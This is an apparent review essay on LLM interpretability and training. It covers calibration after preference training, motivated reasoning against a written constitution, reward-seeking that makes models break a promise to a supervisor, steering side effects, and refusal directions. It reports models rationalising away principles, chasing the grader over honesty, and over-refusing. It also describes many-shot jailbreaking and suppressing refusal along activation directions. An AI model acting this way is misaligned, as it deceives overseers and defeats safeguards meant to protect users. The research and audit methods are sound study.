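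In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how well confidence matched accuracy in four open models that developers had trained on human preferences. They tested several repairs, including temperature scaling and calibration-aware fine-tuning. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a single number, chosen to bring confidence into line with accuracy. Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers.

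| Model | Calibration error after preference training | With temperature scaling | With calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

The fine-tuning also raised accuracy by one to four percentage points and had little effect on how often the models' answers beat other models' answers in comparisons. A stronger version, which also trained the models on the text of the questions, raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left a calibration error of 9%. The table shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is, because Xiao and colleagues chose these four models for their poor calibration. Meta's official version of Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

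They trace the overconfidence to how preference training treats disagreement. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that reflected their preferences would favour it by 70 to 30, but training tends to push the ratio well beyond this. The model then settles on one option in exam questions too, whether or not that option is correct.

Rewards for correct answers have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model with rewards for solving mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its accuracy across five sets of competition problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because more of the confident answers were right. But a measure that counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312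 to 0.362.

### Did the knowledge change, or only the report?

A badly calibrated model may have lost information about which of its answers are likely to be right, or it may still have that information but express it badly. Temperature scaling can help distinguish these cases because it adds no knowledge to the model and doesn't change which answer the model ranks first. It removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error in Xiao and colleagues' four models. Much of the error was therefore a fairly uniform exaggeration of differences that the models still represented.

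Ma and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They measured how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. During reward training, the score for confidence taken from the model's output probabilities fell only from 0.796 to 0.749, while the score for confidence the model stated in words fell from 0.609 to 0.532. After training, the probabilities still distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the model's stated confidence did so barely better than chance.

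Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. Who gave an answer is little evidence of whether it is correct, so this too looks like a fault in reporting.

Ma and colleagues conclude that reward training distorts the model's internal representations. They trained a small separate network to predict whether the reward-trained model's answers were correct, and it did poorly, with a score of 0.575. But the network's only inputs were statistics about the probabilities of the generated words. A probe that reads the model's activations might do better, so this result is weak evidence that the model has lost the information about whether its answers are correct.

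Their own remedy gives the answer and the confidence separate rewards. The model first writes its reasoning and answer, then a number for its confidence. A reward for correctness adjusts only the reasoning and answer. The reward for the confidence number is higher the closer that number is to a target, which combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem. Accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary reward training, and the calibration error was 0.128. An older method that puts both aims into one reward had a similar calibration error, 0.139, but only 56.5% accuracy.

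Ma and colleagues explain the difference with a proof. Raising the probability of correct answers usually raises confidence too, so once a model is overconfident, the change that improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. Giving confidence its own output removes most of the conflict. This separate output resembles the optimality variable in control as inference, although the answer and the confidence still come from the same weights.

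Reward training seems to damage models' reported confidence more than their knowledge. But these experiments used exam questions, where no rule favoured a false answer, so they cannot show what happens to a belief when the approved answer contradicts it.

### When rewards and written principles conflict

Developers often try to correct a model's trained habits by adding written instructions. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested what happens when the instructions contradict earlier rewards. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. In one of five settings, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, taken from a set of 300. In the other four, it advised people choosing between a safe and a risky option, or between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later, and the researchers rewarded it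 for recommending one of the two.

In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. They then gave the model new prompts along with a "constitution", a list of principles that favoured the opposite behaviour. For example, a model rewarded for recommending the immediate benefit received principles that stressed long-term value.

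As training went on, the models followed the constitution less in all five settings. They seldom rejected its principles openly, and instead reinterpreted them or played down the harm. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a psychological term for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. One model argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to fight racism. Another cited a principle of helpfulness to justify taking the immediate benefit, and dismissed the later benefit by writing "I may not even need it in a year". Models reasoned this way whether they were rewarded for caution or for risk, so the effect does not depend on the trained behaviour being harmful.

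To measure the trend, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers also rated 50 examples from a single setting. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.80.

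The design may exaggerate the effect somewhat. In the four advice settings, the prompt asked the model for its preferred answer before it went through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterward. When Howe and Carroll instead just told the model to follow the principles, it complied more often, but compliance still declined with training in most settings. They ran each experiment only once.

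In Smolin and Wilder's terms, the rewards trained a different threshold for action from the one the constitution specified. Yet the model's reasoning often presented the result as a difference in z, its estimate of the facts, describing the harm as smaller than it seemed or the later benefit as less useful. The model may or may not have believed this. Howe and Carroll point out that written reasoning can faithfully record a biased process. To test for belief, an auditor could ask the same model to rate the same harm in a conversation where it has no decision to make. If the low rating persists, the reward has changed a belief, and if it disappears, the model produced the low estimate to suit the decision. Such reasoning can also lead another model checking for violations to approve them.

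Activations may reveal motivated reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one answer. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt. If the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they counted the response as motivated. They kept only cases where the written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

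Given one motivated and one unmotivated case, probes trained on the activations just before the model began to reason scored the motivated one higher 65–82% of the time. In one model, a probe also identified the hinted answer with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and recovered to 95% near the end, which suggests that the model returned to the hint as it settled on an answer.

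These probes detect the hint's influence separately from the reasoning that conceals it, which is relevant to the first test of separation. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not establish whether the features the probes use cause the motivated answers, so steering against those features might have no effect. The motive in their experiment came from the prompt. A habit that reward training builds into the weights may look different, and a probe for it would need its own training examples.

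### Changing beliefs to expose aims

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs directly to test whether reward-trained models pursue what users and developers want or whatever the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as it rewards what developers intend, both aims produce the same behaviour.

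The researchers taught models what the grader and users prefer by training them on synthetic documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, with about 4,600 documents for each party's preferences. Simply telling a model what the grader wants would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another, and a second copy learned the reverse. The two styles were equally good. For example, they might be two ways of building a list in Python.

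The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why the documents must describe two parties who disagree. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that serves its users could infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and would then look like one that serves the grader.

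A simple calculation shows what the two-sided design achieves. Let a be the log-odds that the model uses a style out of habit, g the weight it gives to the grader's wishes, and d the weight it gives to the other party's. If these add up, then

first copy: a + g − d

second copy: a − g + d

difference: 2 × (g − d)

The habit cancels out, and the difference shows which party has more influence. This step was missing from the example of the informed and undecided models, where an observer saw only the sum of a prior tendency and a reward.

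The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. The two copies differed by 86 percentage points, in the grader's favour, in how often they used a style, compared with 33 points for the ordinary model.

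They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot finish its task without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership prefers honesty, and 9% of the time if those preferences were reversed. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time under the same two conditions. The difference in log-odds grew from 0.7 to 4.2, so reward training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded.

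The method assumes that we can change a model's belief without changing its aim, which is the third test of separation. The documents did not fully achieve this. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this was because reading so much about honesty brought it to mind. Comparing the two copies cancels an effect they share, but would not cancel one that favours a particular party. In some tasks, the models also rarely recalled the planted facts. The method cannot show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

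The results matter for developers who retrain a model because it misbehaved. If the model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, punishing the behaviour may teach it only that the grader now penalises that behaviour. The model would then behave better because its beliefs had changed, but its aim would be the same, so the old behaviour could return wherever the model believes it is not being graded.

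## Steering a model while it runs

Retraining a model changes its weights, and the effects can be hard to undo. Steering along a direction leaves the weights unchanged, and a developer can stop it at any time. This seems a promising way to change a rule without changing beliefs, or the reverse, but whether it works depends on what the direction controls.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with putting examples in the prompt, which also changes behaviour without training. In one task, a model reads a sentence of financial news and labels it "Positive", "Neutral" or "Negative". The examples in the prompt swap the meanings of these labels, so that good news might count as "Negative". With few examples, the model mostly keeps to the ordinary meanings, but with enough of them it switches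 to the new ones. Steering towards the new meanings makes the model switch after fewer examples, and steering away from them means it needs more.

### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues describe both influences with one equation:

log-odds of the new behaviour = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

- b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. It is negative if the behaviour is initially unlikely.
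- m is the strength of the steering, which can be positive or negative, and a is how far each unit of strength moves the log-odds.
- N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose value.

They treat a·m + b as the prior and the last term as evidence. If a probe along some direction measures the log-odds of a behaviour, adding m copies of that direction to the activations raises the probe's output by m times the direction's squared length. This shift is the same for every input, so it works like a change of prior.

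In practice, later examples add less than earlier ones. If the contribution of the nth example is proportional to n^(−α), the total from N examples grows roughly as N^(1−α). When α is 0.5, the hundredth example adds a tenth as much as the first. If the examples were independent pieces of evidence, α would be zero and each would add the same amount.

For a made-up version of the labelling task, let b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the new labels become as likely as the old ones when −4 + 0.5√N = 0, which gives √N = 8 and N = 64 examples. If steering adds −1 to the left side, the number of examples needed rises to 100, and if it adds +1, the number falls to 36.

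| Examples in the prompt | New labels, steering term −1 | New labels, no steering | New labels, steering term +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 2% | 5% |
| 36 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 64 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 100 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 256 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

### Why behaviour can change suddenly

The influences add up in log-odds, but probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same steering has a larger effect near the middle. A steering term of +1 raises the probability of the new labels by 3 percentage points when the prompt has no examples, and by 23 points when it has 64. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it switches completely at the point where the new labels become more likely.

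Two influences that look weak separately can therefore be decisive together. In the same example, a steering term of +2 alone gives the new labels a probability of 12%, 36 examples alone give 27%, and the two together give 73%. A developer who tests a steered model only with short prompts could miss this combined effect.

The equation also shows that steering cannot make a rule absolute, because, like any soft prior, it only delays the switch. Keeping the old labels ahead until there are 1,000 examples would take a steering term of about −12. Attackers already use "many-shot jailbreaking", in which they fill a long prompt with examples of a model breaking its rules until the real model does the same.

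### How well the equation fits

The main tests used personas. The model was asked whether it would make a given statement and answered yes or no. The examples in the prompt showed the answers a certain character would give, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues combined 29 steering strengths with 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. They fitted the four constants to the results for most of the steering strengths and predicted the results for the rest.

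In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which behaviour switched. The second figure is the stricter test, because many of the probabilities were close to 1, which made them easy to predict. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, although the correlation for Qwen's switching points was lower, at 0.91. The correlation was 0.96 on the relabelled sentiment task.

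Most of the models tested were small. The equation also fitted the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, but even that model is far behind today's best. The equation describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, so it may predict a single conversation less well. It also covers only whether a behaviour is present or absent. Even in the sentiment task, which has three labels, it compares only the new labelling scheme with the old one.

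Steering also works only within a limited range of strengths. When it was too strong, the models' answers approached chance, even after many examples. A developer therefore can't count on a very large negative steering term to counteract a very long prompt. In one model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The model may represent these behaviours in some other way, or the method may have failed to find the right direction.

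*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicitly describing a personality in the prompt consistently overrides steering. This fits the idea that steering sets a prior, which strong enough evidence can outweigh.

### What the "belief" is about

Bigelow and colleagues call the log-odds the model's belief in a concept, but it is a belief about which behaviour fits the situation. A model that labels good news "Negative" after 100 examples has learned how to use the labels in this conversation, without necessarily representing the news as bad.

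The equation cannot show whether steering has also changed a belief about the world. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, a constant shift in the log-odds could come from a change in the general tendency to act, the belief z or the threshold τ. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask the steered model other questions about the same news, such as whether the company's profits rose. If those answers stay the same, the steering has probably changed only how the model uses the labels.

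### Side effects

The argument that steering acts like a prior assumes that directions for different concepts are nearly orthogonal, so that moving along one leaves the others alone. Bigelow and colleagues measured only the behaviour they were steering. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured what happens to other behaviours, using 18 datasets that cover nine areas:

- refusal of harmful requests
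- bias, in two forms: stereotyped assumptions and agreement with toxic statements
- hallucination, also in two forms: contradicting the text in the prompt and making unsupported claims
- social behaviours, such as flattering the user or posing as human
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and whether the model distorts a text when rewording it
- moral and political judgement

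The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to reduce refusals, each form of bias, and both forms of hallucination. They used five steering methods, two of which remove a direction from the activations and three of which add one. In the standard setup, they rejected any setting that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests.

Suppressing refusal worked best. The two methods that remove a direction achieved more than half of the possible change in Llama and Qwen. No method achieved more than 20% of the possible reduction in bias, perhaps because the models already scored well. Results for hallucination varied widely.

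Siu and colleagues use "entanglement" to mean the typical size of the changes in areas they were not steering, so it relates to the third test of separation, separate change. The table gives entanglement in percentage points, as a root-mean-square average, which counts rises and falls alike. The figures for moral judgement exclude political views.

| Aim of the steering | Social behaviours | Moral judgement | Epistemic integrity | Reasoning | Refusal |
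|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | (target) |
| Less hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Less bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Social behaviours and moral judgement changed most, and reasoning hardly changed. The largest drop in a social behaviour score was 76%. Harmful changes made up 84% of the total change, measured by squared size. The main exception was epistemic integrity, which improved more than it worsened when the researchers suppressed refusal.

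The side effects also differed between models. Suppressing refusal made Llama much worse on toxic statements and moral questions but hardly affected Qwen. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political leaning up to 28% to the left and Llama's up to 25% to the right. A developer therefore cannot assume that results from one model will hold for another.

Conditional steering can reduce side effects by applying the direction only when the prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for. For refusal, this was as effective as the strongest steering, with far fewer side effects. But it worked poorly for bias, because the system couldn't easily distinguish the relevant prompts from ordinary ones. When the researchers used it to stop Llama from contradicting its prompt, the model became more biased, did worse on moral questions and refused fewer harmful requests.

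These results do not clearly separate changes in rules from changes in belief. The epistemic integrity score combines knowledge of facts with faithfulness in rewording, so it can change even if the model's beliefs do not. Some hallucination tests give the model a text that contradicts what it knows and count an answer as correct if it follows the text. Steering that improves this score may make the model defer to the prompt, which is a rule about which evidence to use. The models also had to answer immediately, in at most 64 tokens, so the benchmark does not show whether reasoning first would reduce the side effects.

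### Superposition as an explanation

Siu and colleagues suggest that side effects may come from superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space can hold only as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions, so the directions for some concepts must overlap. For example, three directions can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. Adding one unit along the first direction then lowers the reading along each of the other two by half a unit.

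*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that overlap between concepts may cause little interference if only a few are active at a time. Steering could increase interference by adding large amounts of one concept to every input, even where it would normally be absent.

Siu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because they did not trace any side effect to particular overlapping concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, also describes superposition as unproven in large language models.

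*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar directions have similar effects, using 67 behaviours in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. The similarity of two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, which suggests that overlap between directions is not the main cause.

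Similarity fails to predict side effects partly because it is symmetric, while side effects often are not. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough. An auditor who used the model's stated uncertainty to judge its beliefs could therefore mistake a change of style for a change of belief. A single pattern, ranging from brief answers to long ones with more explanation and initiative, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects.

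Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately created a side effect of steering. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about a fictional character called Ducky, who explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Afterwards, steering the model towards the rubber-duck style also made it discourage friendships, in up to 70% of answers at the most effective settings. The trained model did not do this without steering, and steering had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

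The researchers then removed the direction for discouraging friendships from the steering direction, which made the two orthogonal. The model still discouraged friendships in up to 60% of answers, so overlap cannot fully explain the effect. Bigelow and colleagues' theory suggests another explanation. If steering leads the model to infer that it should behave like Ducky, Ducky's other habits will follow even if the directions don't overlap.

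Forcing directions to be orthogonal can also weaken steering or fail to separate related traits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering became much less effective when researchers made the directions for five personality traits strictly orthogonal. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found the method useful overall, but it had trouble separating warmth from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The training data contained few clear cases of warmth without sycophancy.

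### What steering can change on its own

Within a moderate range, steering can raise or lower the odds of a chosen behaviour by a fairly predictable amount, usually with little effect on reasoning. It may also change the model's other rules, even if their directions are orthogonal to the one being steered.

Researchers can predict some of the side effects of steering. Ong and colleagues used ordinary, unsteered text to learn how a change in one layer's activations affects a later layer, where probes measure each behaviour. For the largest predicted side effects, this method correctly predicted 68–78% of the time whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted the size of the effects less well, so it is mainly useful for choosing what to test.

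A steering direction that works is also weak evidence about where a model stores a rule. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding random orthogonal directions to steering directions for formality, politeness and sentiment hardly changed their effects. Many different directions can therefore produce the same behaviour. To find out whether suppressing refusal changes a model's recognition of harm, or whether steering a censored model changes what it believes, researchers need to measure the rule and the belief separately.

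## Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

When a chat model declines to help someone build a weapon, it seems to judge from the wording that the request could cause harm, and to follow a rule against helping with harmful requests. The judgement is mainly about evidence, although what counts as harm also depends on values. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, z is the probability that the request is harmful, and τ is the level at which the model refuses.

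*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi and colleagues, reported in 2024 that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. The researchers found it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so the direction might represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both.

### Reading harm and refusal in different places

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognising a harmful request from refusing it by reading activations at two tokens in the prompt. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.) One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. They tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

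Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so their mistakes are the informative cases. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations for these mistakes with typical activations for requests the models handled correctly.

| Type of mistake | At the end of the request, activations resemble | At the end of the prompt, activations resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts a harmful request | Harmful requests | Accepted requests |
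| Model refuses a harmless request | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

The activations at the end of the request therefore reflect harm, and those at the end of the prompt reflect what the model is about to do. The harmfulness direction is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. The refusal direction is the average activation at the end of the prompt for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

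Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation. The activations at the end of the prompt might also represent harm, but with errors that lead the model to accept some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. To rule this out, they had to change each direction and see what happened.

### The reply-inversion test

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a question for which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse lead to different answers. The prompt describes a user's request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

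When asked whether a request to make a cake is harmful, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". When asked the same question about a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". The refusal direction thus seems to promote words associated with refusing, even when they are the wrong answer to the question.

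A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing typical refusal words. Because the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" in the test, it could also hide a simultaneous increase in the model's judgement of how harmful the request is. The test is therefore better evidence that the harmfulness direction changes this judgement than that the refusal direction does not.

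Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared the harm direction with a random direction of the same size.

Measuring a model's judgement of harm separately from its refusals is useful even if the refusals are unreliable. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request if the activations it produces resemble those of harmful requests, whatever the model replies. On harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. The models' judgement of harm also hardly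 changed when the researchers trained them to accept harmful requests.

### How much moral knowledge affects refusal

A model could base its refusals on everything it knows about right and wrong, or on a much narrower signal. Reblitz-Richardson studied this mainly in OLMo 3 7B, for which the developer, Ai2, has released versions from many stages of training. The directions that represent moral content formed during pretraining, and later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. The model therefore learned mostly about morality before it learned the rule of refusing harmful requests.

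The main experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request in each pair to the other, but only along a limited number of moral directions, and measured how much of a full copy's effect this reproduced.

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
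| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three, near the 33% that Reblitz-Richardson got by copying a single harm direction. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the model's moral knowledge. But the sample was small, and a confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero.

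In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement. Suppressing refusal also reduced Llama's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, but OLMo's only from 75% to 73%. Llama therefore fails the test of separate change, which OLMo nearly passes. Llama's drop fits Siu and colleagues' finding that suppressing refusal made the model much worse on moral questions.

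### How a judgement leads to a refusal

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, something must connect them. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the connection in attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen3 8B has 1,152 attention heads.

Frank compared 120 sensitive prompts with matched ordinary ones. In Qwen, the sensitive prompts concerned Chinese politics. For each pair, Frank measured how much less likely the sensitive prompt made the ordinary answer, then swapped one attention head's activations between the two prompts to see how this gap changed. One of the ten candidate heads, in a middle layer, stood out. Giving it the ordinary activations on a sensitive prompt closed 1.13% of the gap. Giving it the sensitive activations on an ordinary prompt had an effect of 0.34% in the other direction. These effects are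 tiny, but none of 10,000 random simulations produced a combined effect as large.

When Frank disabled this head, five of the six later heads tested contributed less to refusal. Frank concludes that the middle head acts as a trigger and the later ones as amplifiers. Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B have a similar arrangement in different layers.

| Model | Effect of ordinary activations on a sensitive prompt | Effect of sensitive activations on an ordinary prompt | Later heads weakened by disabling the trigger |
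|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

These measurements cover the models' internal workings and the probabilities they give to fixed text, and Frank warns that they cannot replace tests of what a model writes. In Phi-4-mini, human raters counted 33 refusals in 33 responses normally and 32 in 33 with the trigger head disabled, so disabling that head alone had no clear effect. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8 in 33. In Gemma, even a broad intervention left 29 refusals in 30 responses. An auditor therefore could not find out whether a model will refuse just by checking the trigger head.

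In some models, the link between judging a request harmful and refusing it also develops while the model writes. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. When they added the harm direction once, at a middle layer, the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. When they added it again for every new token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size changed about 13% of its answers to harmful requests. An auditor who examines only the activations before the reply would miss much of this process.

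### More than one refusal direction

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* challenges the idea that a single direction controls refusal. It reports an automated search for directions in versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. To qualify, a direction had to make refusal more likely when added and less likely when removed, with little effect on harmless requests.

Many directions qualified, and they formed "concept cones". A cone contains every direction you can make by adding positive amounts of a few basic ones. With two basic directions, the cone is the wedge between them. All the models had refusal cones with up to five dimensions, and larger models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

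Different directions can also affect how a model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reviews work on eleven categories of refusal, which found that steering along any category's direction produced refusals about equally well. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded or justified its refusals. The paper itself divides the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B into parts that match different categories, and reports that suppressing the features behind one part selectively reduces refusals in the matching category.

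The choice of direction also affects how much suppressing refusal changes a model's other behaviour. Using the standard direction lowered seven models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Using the directions from the automated search lowered the scores by only 2 to 4 points, so some of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness came from using an imprecise direction.

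### Why orthogonal directions can affect each other

A small example shows how a later layer can link two orthogonal directions. Let x be the reading along one of them and y the reading along the other. Suppose the later layer computes

new y = y + max(0, x − 1)

Neural networks often use functions like max(0, …), which replaces negative numbers with zero. If x is 3 and y is 1, the new y is 3. Removing the first direction sets x to 0. Because the directions are orthogonal, y stays at 1 in the current layer, but the new y falls from 3 to 1.

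The effect also depends on the input. If x had been 0.5, removing it would have changed nothing, because max(0, x − 1) would already have been zero. A researcher who tested only prompts with low values of x would wrongly conclude that the directions were independent.

In *The Geometry of Refusal*, removing either of two orthogonal refusal directions made the other weaker in later layers. The researchers therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged in every layer. They found several refusal directions that came close to this standard, which suggests that models have more than one mechanism for refusing.

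A single cosine can also mislead because it depends on where you measure it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B are closely aligned in the middle layers but nearly orthogonal in later ones. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the end of the prompt, where the model settles on a response, vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions can easily have a cosine of 0.4.

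### Harm and language

Chat models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in a less widely used language. They may fail to recognise the harm, or they may recognise it and fail to refuse.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, broke the activations of three models into small features and compared those linked to harm with those that identify the language, across eight languages. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two sets of features overlapped, with average cosine similarities of about 0.30 and 0.34. In Gemma 2 9B, they were mostly separate. Suppressing harm features on Hindi prompts led all three models to give fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi. Replacing Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones reduced the share of Vietnamese in Qwen's answers by 61 percentage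 points.

But Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose these features because they predict harmful answers, which depend on both the judgement and the rule. Kompella and Mahajan measured the harm of the request itself. In Sarvam-30B, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, although the English signal was stronger. The languages differed much more in the last layers, where the model produces its refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues for the same explanation. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, report that refusal directions found in one language work in others.

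At least in Sarvam-30B, the weaker refusals in Indian languages seem to arise mainly after the model has recognised the harm. If so, developers could improve them by strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing, without reteaching the model what is harmful.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the model often correctly judges such requests to be harmless but refuses them anyway, applying the rule without the judgement of harm that should trigger it.

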